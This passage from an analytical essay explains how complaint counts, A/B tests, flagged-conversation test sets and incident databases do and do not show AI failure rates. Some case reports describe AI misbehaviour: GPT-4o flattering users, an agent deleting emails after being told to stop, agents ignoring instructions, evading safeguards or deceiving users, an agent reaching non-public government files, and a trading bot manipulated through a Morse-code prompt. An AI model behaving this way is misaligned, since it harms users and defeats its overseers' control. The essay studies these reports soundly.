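The *reporting odds ratio* compares invented citations with the other complaints instead of with the total:

(120 / 1,880) ÷ (60 / 2,940) ≈ 3.1

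Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% range for the first ratio is about 2.2 to 4.1. A common rule in drug safety flags a drug-reaction pair with at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. This table easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 55.

The odds ratio removes some differences in reporting. If model A has a bigger report button and its users report every kind of failure three times as often, both numbers in its row triple and the odds ratio stays at 3.1. If users of both models are twice as likely to report an invented citation as any other failure, the odds ratio also stays the same, but the proportional reporting ratio falls to 2.9. Neither ratio can remove a difference that affects only one cell of the table. For example, model A's users may report more invented citations because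 it is popular with law students, who often ask for citations and look them up, or because a newspaper just ran a story about a lawyer who trusted the model.

Neither ratio compares failure rates, because the table leaves out the number of answers. If model A gave 1,000,000 answers and model B gave 200,000, users complained about invented citations 12 times per 100,000 answers from model A and 30 times per 100,000 from model B. Model B's rate is two and a half times as high. These complaints make up a smaller share of model B's total only because its rate of other complaints exceeds model A's by an even larger factor.

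A surge in one kind of complaint can also hide another. Suppose an update makes model A flatter people and 4,000 users complain about that. Complaints about invented citations now make up 120 of its 6,000 reports, or 2%, and both ratios drop to 1.0, although users complain about citations as much as before. If the company instead fixes something unrelated to citations and halves model A's other complaints, the proportional reporting ratio rises from 3.0 to 5.7.

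News coverage of AI outages often includes shares like these. According to Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API*, 41% of the problems reported to the outage-tracking site Downdetector during a Claude outage on August 24, 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 31% involved the chatbot. In another outage five weeks later, the chatbot drew most of the reports. Neither split shows which product failed more often, because the shares also depend on how many people were using each product and how quickly they complain.

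The sensible response to a ratio of 3.0 is to read the 120 reports, then give both models the same citation-heavy questions and check their answers.

### Watching the report rate

To detect a change over time, a company can chart thumbs-downs per thousand answers each day and set *control limits*, the bounds that ordinary variation should stay within. The invented company gives about 33,000 answers a day and gets about 133 thumbs-downs, or 4.0 per thousand. If reports arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of 11.5. Limits three standard deviations above and below the average are 5.0 and 3.0 per thousand, and a day should fall outside them by chance about once a year.

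The chart detects large changes quickly. If the failure rate rises by half, from 3.2% to 4.8%, the average rises to just under 5.0 per thousand, and about four days in ten cross the upper limit. The chart is much worse at detecting small changes. If a bug affects 0.8% of answers and ruins all of them, the company gets about 16 extra thumbs-downs a day, and the count crosses the limit about one day in fifteen. If the bug ruins only a quarter of them, an alarm would probably take months.

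A *cumulative sum* chart detects small, lasting changes better because it adds up the excess from day to day. The company could add each day's count minus 141 to a running total, reset the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and investigate when the total passes 46. This would detect the 16 extra reports in about a week on average.

These figures are optimistic because real counts vary more than the formula predicts. Weekends differ from weekdays, and one annoyed customer can submit forty reports. If the true standard deviation is twice as large, the limits widen to 1.9 and 6.1 per thousand, and the company would need about two weeks instead of two or three days to detect the rise from 3.2% to 4.8%. The company should set its limits from its own past data.

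Nor does crossing a limit mean that the model has changed. The newspaper story in the earlier example would take thumbs-downs from 4.0 to 6.0 per thousand. A launch has a similar effect, because it brings in new users with new tasks and sets old users looking for faults. (This is stimulated reporting again, and the rise in worrying conversations in Claude's feedback data could partly come from a similar change in who leaves ratings.)

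The best protection against publicity and self-selection is to randomly assign users to the old or new version over the same period, which is called an *A/B test*. Publicity then affects both groups equally, and users can't pick the version that suits them. Ratings in an A/B test will still favor the worse version if users prefer its answers.

### Complaints that turned out to be right

Before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI ran an A/B test on it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that in these tests the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. Its scores on OpenAI's standard test questions also looked good, but the release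 process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback to train the model. For this update, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward a model for good answers. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, regardless of how good its answers are. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

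The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Users had been posting whole answers in public, so anyone could see what was wrong with them. The update might well have looked like an improvement on a chart of thumbs-downs, so a company should also investigate when thumbs-downs drop below the chart's lower limit.

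#### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic took far longer to deal with a fault that was harder to see. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the bug used in the chart example. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, where the answers came out worse. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

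By then there were two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration. On August 29, a change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change because it seemed routine.

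The complaints were also contradictory. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. On September 9, Willison (2025) quoted a statement on the company's status page that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was a fair description of the share of requests over most of the month, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

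Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Besides adding to the count of complaints, a thumbs-down therefore gave engineers an example they could read.

Reports also showed that the word-dropping bug affected more models than Anthropic knew. The company had withdrawn the faulty code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, then noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fit the same bug. It added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12.

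A few reports can be enough to detect a change when the symptom is rare, as with the stray Thai characters. If a company normally gets one complaint a month about a symptom, the chance of three or more on a given day is about 1 in 170,000. Complaints that "Claude got worse" arrive every day, so a small increase in them is weak evidence of a change. Sorting reports by symptom before charting them probably helps more than using a more sophisticated formula.

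#### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, but this time the model itself hadn't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) traced a wave of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits had made the program seem frozen. Users soon said that the program felt less intelligent. Anthropic had expected a small loss, since medium had scored slightly lower in its own tests. It added notices showing people how to change the setting, but most stayed on medium, and it eventually restored the higher default.

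On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices, and some said they were hitting their usage limits sooner. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's staff. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug harder to reproduce inside Anthropic, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

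In the third change, on April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction.

| Change | In use from | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
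|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 28 (withdrawal began) | 4 |
| Claude: wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code: word limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

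The time in the last row is short because engineers were already investigating. The public waited longer for an explanation, which Anthropic published on April 23, 50 days after the first Claude Code change. As in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

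The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, through which other companies' software uses the same models. This difference should have narrowed the search. Complaints concentrated in one product and rare in another suggest a fault in the first product, provided that users of both would notice and complain about a fault in the model.

Outsiders also tried to measure the decline, with mixed results. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* describes the argument in mid-April. Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD had analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. The three confirmed changes all came later, so they can't explain everything she found. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, pointed out that the program now showed less of Claude's reasoning. If her analysis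 relied on the visible reasoning, that change alone could make the reasoning look shallower. Others pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft noted that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed little where the tasks overlapped.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of a security firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure is hard to interpret without the method behind it, and it can't be compared with the 3% from Anthropic's test of one change. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. Those numbers compare models and show almost no change between the Claude versions, so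 they are not evidence of a decline in March.

Nolan also describes users who felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's early replies had seemed to blame them. The company denied that it had been less than open. But it was in a difficult position in March, when it had many complaints but its tests showed nothing wrong. A company can easily believe its tests in that situation.

An outage is much easier to confirm, because every affected user notices that a chatbot won't answer and the company's servers record the errors. NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage* reports that on September 29, 2026, Anthropic opened an investigation into failed requests at 14:21 UTC and had applied a first fix by 14:41. Downdetector had more than 11,000 reports within minutes of that.

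We know about the quality problems above because the companies found a cause and published it. Waves of complaints for which no cause is found rarely get a detailed account. Nobody has a full list of them, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often the complainers are right.

### Tests built from flagged conversations

Companies also reuse complaints as test questions. OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed, and tests each new model on them. It has published a series of improvements measured this way, along with results on difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

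| New model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | its predecessor | 22.5% fewer hallucinations (with web search) | 26.8% fewer (with web search) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | claims 33% less likely to be false | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | claims 23% more likely to be correct | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |

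The figures in the first row come from VentureBeat, those in the second from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, those in the third from its system card for GPT‑5.5, and those in the last from its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

#### Fewer false claims, almost as many wrong answers

The GPT-5.5 card also reports that the model's responses contained a factual error 3% less often than those of GPT-5.4, a much smaller improvement than the card's first figure. OpenAI attributes the difference between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims in each response.

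Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 makes ten claims per response, 5% of them are false, and errors occur independently. Then 40% of its responses contain an error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer false claims, which seems the most likely reading, then 3.85% of GPT-5.5's claims are false. With ten claims per response, 32% of its responses would contain an error, about a fifth fewer than for GPT-5.4. For the reduction to be only 3%, GPT-5.5 would have to make between 12 and 13 claims per response. Its responses would then contain 0.48 false claims on average, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5.4.

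The improvement may also be small because the flagged conversations are so hard that almost every response contains some error. Fixing a few claims would then rarely make a whole response correct. If 30% of claims are false, 97% of ten-claim responses contain an error, and cutting false claims by 23% lowers that share only to 93%.

GPT-5.4 had shown a similar gap, with 33% fewer false claims but only 18% fewer responses containing an error. Users press thumbs-down on a whole response, so the response figures predict complaints better.

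Answer length could have the opposite effect for GPT-5.5 Instant, whose answers OpenAI describes as tighter than its predecessor's. If the 37.3% drop is in the number of inaccurate claims and not their share, some of it may come from the model making fewer claims. But OpenAI's system card for the model measures the share of claims that are wrong, which makes this less likely.

#### Why a second try looks like progress

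Choosing test questions because an older model failed on them tends to favour the newer model. A language model doesn't give the same answer every time, so some of its failures happen by chance, and even the older model would get many of those questions right on a second try.

Suppose the old model answers 10,000 questions, of which 250 are hard for it and the rest are easy. It fails on 50% of the hard questions and 2% of the easy ones, which gives 125 + 195 = 320 failures and matches the invented company's usual failure rate of 3.2%. For simplicity, we assume users flag all 320. The table shows the expected number of failures when various models answer those 320 questions.

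| Who answers | Failures out of 320 |
|---|---|
| The old model, original answers | 320 |
| The old model, second try | about 66 |
| A new model with the same weaknesses | about 66 |
| A new model, just as good overall, with different weaknesses | about 9 |

A company that compared the new model's answers with the original ones would measure 79% fewer failures even if the new model were no better. Having the old model answer again avoids this error. OpenAI seems to do this, since its cards say that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models.

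Giving the old model a second try on the flagged questions doesn't solve the problem in the last row. In that row, 250 of the 10,000 questions are hard for each model, but not the same 250. Both models fail on 3.2% of all the questions, yet on the flagged ones the new model fails 87% less often than the old model does on its second try. A test made from the new model's failures would favour the old model by just as much.

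How much this selection inflates OpenAI's figures depends on which models produced the flagged failures. OpenAI says only that users of "prior models" flagged the conversations. If most came from models older than both of those being compared, the inflation would be smaller, because neither model produced the failures. If selection explained most of the improvement, we would also expect larger gains on the flagged conversations than on the high-stakes questions, but both Instant models improved more on the high-stakes questions. This is only weak evidence, because the high-stakes questions may also include ones that older models were known to get wrong.

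OpenAI states in both GPT-5.5 cards that the flagged conversations are not representative of ChatGPT's traffic. A headline that shortens "37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations" to "37% more accurate" is misleading because it omits this limit.

Flagged conversations also contain only the errors that somebody noticed. In the invented company's confirmed reports, 80% of the failures are misread questions and 20% are factual errors, but misread questions make up only 25% of all failures and factual errors make up 75%. Suppose a new model halves the misread questions and makes 20% more factual errors. On a test set built from the reports, its failures drop by 36%. In actual use, misread questions fall from 8,000 to 4,000 a month and factual errors rise from 24,000 to 28,800, so total failures rise by 2.5%. To avoid wrongly concluding that the new model fails less often, the company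 could test both models on the same random sample of ordinary questions and use the flagged conversations only to check whether particular known errors have come back.

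## What public incident records show

The comparisons so far used a company's own thumbs-downs, logs and answer counts. Outsiders have to rely on public records, such as databases of AI incidents, complaints to regulators and screenshots that users post online. Some of the worst known failures appear in these records, but ordinary ones almost never do. The invented company's 32,000 wrong answers a month would probably add nothing to any public database unless a journalist wrote about one of them.

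### How a case enters a database

The two best-known databases depend mostly on press coverage. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe a new incident. The database covers alleged harms and near-harms, so an entry can rest on an untested claim and isn't a confirmed report in the sense used earlier.

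The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by its founder (McGregor, 2026). Several reports can concern the same incident, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents at about that time. It also found that 123 named people had sent in 84% of 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across in their own reading, though some also run searches. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of volunteers reads.

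The second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is compiled mostly by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its news articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither.

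Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case has to pass to enter an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and pass the record on. A database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit that database's definition of an incident. The losses multiply, as they do in the reporting chain. If half the cases that reached each filter got through it, one in 64 would enter the database.

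The share of incidents that reach public records is unknown and must differ greatly between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking answer from an American chatbot to be recorded easily if it goes viral, but think a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country has little chance of being recorded. Most wrong answers from a chatbot go unreported because the only person who saw the answer believed it.

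Invented legal citations are much more likely to be recorded, because opposing lawyers and judges check them and courts publish their rulings. Of 19 entries about errors in formal records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, at least nine came from legal proceedings. A citation that a chatbot invented for a student's essay has no such route into the database, so these counts don't show that chatbots make up more court cases than journal articles.

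### Growth in the counts

The AIID's annual count rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to the security consultancy RockCyber, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. Both numbers may change because editors keep adding old cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes of past years' counts.

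The database's editor publishes a list of new entries every three months. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) listed 101. The February 2026 edition had 108, the May edition 109 and the August edition 148, which was 36% more than in May.

Part of that rise came from searches by the editor, Atherton. He had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, so he searched the local press, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Without them, the rise would have been at most 22%. A search of news sources across the Balkans had also raised the previous quarter's total. Atherton says that such clusters don't measure how often harms occurred in a place, and that his thematic groupings don't measure frequency either.

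Entries can also appear years after the incident. Those added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest in June 2021, after police in Maryland relied on facial recognition, and a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, to which an AI-assisted navigation system allegedly contributed.

Most of the 148 entries aren't about language models giving bad answers. Atherton's groups for scams, political influence, sexual imagery and other fake media contain 76 of them, mostly concerning images, video and voices made to deceive or humiliate people. Robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems account for another 18, and the group about chatbots and personal risk, which includes delusions and self-harm, has 11. A reported 55% rise in AI incidents is therefore almost no evidence about whether chatbots have become less reliable.

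In a 2026 blog post, the AI Incident Database (AIID) called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed this to a "study". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the episode as a warning to word such statements carefully. McGregor, a co-author of that paper, lists the same Guardian article among the database's achievements in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026).

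The OECD's monitor is much larger. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it, and about 17,000 by mid-September 2026. The OECD also notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news. Using a share corrects for growing press interest in AI, but the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about product launches and share prices. The proportional reporting ratio has the same weakness, because it also depends on the number of other reports.

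#### From 77 entries to three cases

To test what public incident counts mean for one kind of harm, Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm by a user in the United States, or failed to discourage it.

In the OECD's monitor, a language model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Some duplicates arise because the monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so the same death can appear several times if newspapers return to the story when the family sues and again when the case settles.

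The monitor can also undercount. One of its entries, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), is about a study of nearly 700 separate cases but adds only one to the total.

In the AI Incident Database, the language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented, because one entry can cover many victims. The totals were 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms and the other about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI's estimate counts distressed users, not bad answers, so it shouldn't be included in the total for this kind of harm.

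Mengesha and colleagues call the database count a hard lower bound because the true harm can't be smaller than what is already on record. This is right in principle, and a lower bound is the most useful number an incident database can provide. But the count is a valid lower bound only after someone has removed duplicates, read the entries and checked that they describe the harm in question. For this example, the defensible minimum for 2025 is a handful of people, and some of those cases rest on claims in lawsuits.

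#### One case can be enough

Incident records are more useful for learning whether a failure is possible and how it happens than for estimating how often it occurs. In one AI Incident Database (AIID) entry from 2026, a user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta and carried on after she told it to stop. Engineers who build similar agents can test for both problems without knowing how common they are.

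### Complaints and screenshots

Consumer regulators receive complaints that may never reach the press or the AI company. Gizmodo published complaints about ChatGPT that people had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In one from March 2025, a parent reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication, and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. She hadn't contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number.

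Her son was the user, and he apparently saw nothing wrong with the answers, so complaints from relatives can reveal failures that users' own feedback would not. In another complaint, from Florida, the user began to doubt the chatbot only afterwards: "I realized the entire emotional and spiritual experience had been generated synthetically".

These complaints contain little evidence. The parent's account is a third-person summary that doesn't include the conversation, so a reader can't check what ChatGPT wrote or what her son had asked. People also have to know that a federal agency accepts complaints about chatbots before they can file one.

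The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts of sessions with chatbots and AI agents that people had shared on X, and searched them for what it calls scheming. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including systems that ignored instructions, evaded safeguards, deceived users, or deleted emails and files without permission. The OECD's monitor logged the study as one entry.

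The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from start to end. Because this could reflect growing interest in the subject, the researchers also counted posts that discussed scheming, and that count rose only 1.7-fold. Dividing the first increase by the second leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that this measure of attention doesn't explain.

The study's count is more careful than most incident counts, but it doesn't adjust for how much people used agents. If people ran 2.9 times as many agent sessions in March as in October and shared them at the same rate, that would account for the remaining rise. Agents also became able to do more damage as people gave them access to email and files, and people are more likely to post about a deleted inbox on X than about a mildly disobedient answer. The 698 incidents are 0.4% of the transcripts collected, but that share isn't a failure rate, because people choose which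 sessions to post and tend to post the strange ones. The study is good evidence that these behaviours happen outside laboratories, but it doesn't establish that chatbots "increasingly" disobey, as the headline of the OECD's entry claims.

### Checking the press record against a complete one

Public incident records can be checked against mandatory reports for self-driving cars, but not for chatbots. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and total mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025.

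The AI Incident Database (AIID) had at most 4 incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The AIID had no incidents in just over half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which wasn't statistically significant.

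Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the AIID's entries and once using California's reports. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The press record alone could not have shown whether a given month was good or bad.

Some of the mismatch must come from a difference in scope, because the AIID series included Tesla's driver-assistance systems and some incidents outside California, neither of which belongs in the state's reports. But a single fatal crash can also dominate the news for weeks while twenty minor collisions get no coverage, and adjusting the dates would not correct for that.

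The raw number of AIID incidents was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. That may be right, but the decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data also fit no change in the rate.

Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts interpret the records. As a demonstration, they used only entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) to identify when Cruise began operating in California (an incident in June 2022) and when it stopped (October 2023). Both dates matched changes in risk, but they already knew the industry's history, so this is a weak test. In a stronger test, experts would judge a new technology from press reports before anyone collected the full data.

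### Estimating a rate from public sources

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate for chatbots and self-harm from public data without relying on the incident counts. Their method separates *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, from the harm itself. Here, exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

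The estimate starts with published numbers of weekly ChatGPT users, takes the American share and scales it up to include other companies' chatbots. It then applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate of harm uses rates inferred from OpenAI's published test results: about 60% of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were unsatisfactory until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

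| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| With a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, total harm rose by two-thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. Incident counts alone would have suggested that chatbots were getting worse. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, exposure rose and harm per conversation did not in 59% of runs. About 32% were inconclusive, and in 10% both rose. These shares depend on margins of error that the researchers chose by judgment, a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure.

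The totals in the second row are probably far too high because OpenAI measured the share of unsatisfactory responses on conversations it describes as challenging. Results on difficult prompts can be hundreds of times worse than in ordinary traffic, as its harassment scores showed. The estimate also assumes that the 0.15% from October 2025 applied throughout 2024, and that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users.

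Mengesha and colleagues argue that errors like these matter less for a trend, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out. The direction of the trend seems more believable than the totals. But the errors cancel only if the new models improved as much on ordinary conversations as on the challenging ones, and companies work hardest on the cases they test. Dividing the 4 million by the three cases in the OECD's monitor also wouldn't give a valid multiplier, since the first is a count of inadequate responses and the second is mostly a count of deaths and injuries.

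All the important figures in this calculation came from OpenAI. Outsiders could improve the arithmetic, but OpenAI could replace most of it by reviewing a random sample of the conversations.

### What companies have to report

Laws could in principle bring such data into the open, as California's rules for self-driving cars do. The reporting duties for AI in general are much narrower. This is how Mengesha and colleagues describe them:

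| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | a handful of developers of the most advanced models | catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | a similar handful | much the same | the state |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | the model's provider | a serious incident | the EU AI Office |
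| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers and deployers | a serious incident | national authorities |

A wrong answer about a drug dose would almost certainly fall outside both American laws, no matter how badly it harmed the person who asked. The European definition of a serious incident is broader, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

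None of these laws requires the individual reports to be public. The European reports go to different bodies, and no one is required to combine them. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports, and they don't expect the current and planned rules to add much public data. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025.

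The EU rules also require providers of high-risk systems and of the riskiest general-purpose models to monitor their products after release. This requirement comes closer to producing a failure rate, because providers must collect and analyse data even if no catastrophe has occurred. But the rules don't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could comply and publish numbers that can't be compared, or no numbers.

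#### Why companies keep quiet

AI companies could contribute more to incident databases than anyone else, but McGregor says that eight years after he began work on the AIID, they haven't done so as he hoped. He attributes this to legal liability, since a company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone creates a document that the victim's lawyers can demand in court. American hospitals in the 1980s were likewise less willing to report device problems when a patient had been injured.

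McGregor adds that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, but keep them internal. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, which would make the products safer without showing the public how often they fail. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where companies are used to sharing information. He also mentions H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, which would define types of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

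Companies can also be slow to notice and report incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's reports to count incidents would have missed this one until September.

Delays of this kind are common in public records. In the AIID, the average gap between event and report was 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Epidemiologists correct for late reports by using past delays to estimate how many recent cases are still to be reported. Abraham and colleagues apply the same correction to the AIID, but it cannot account for incidents that are never reported.
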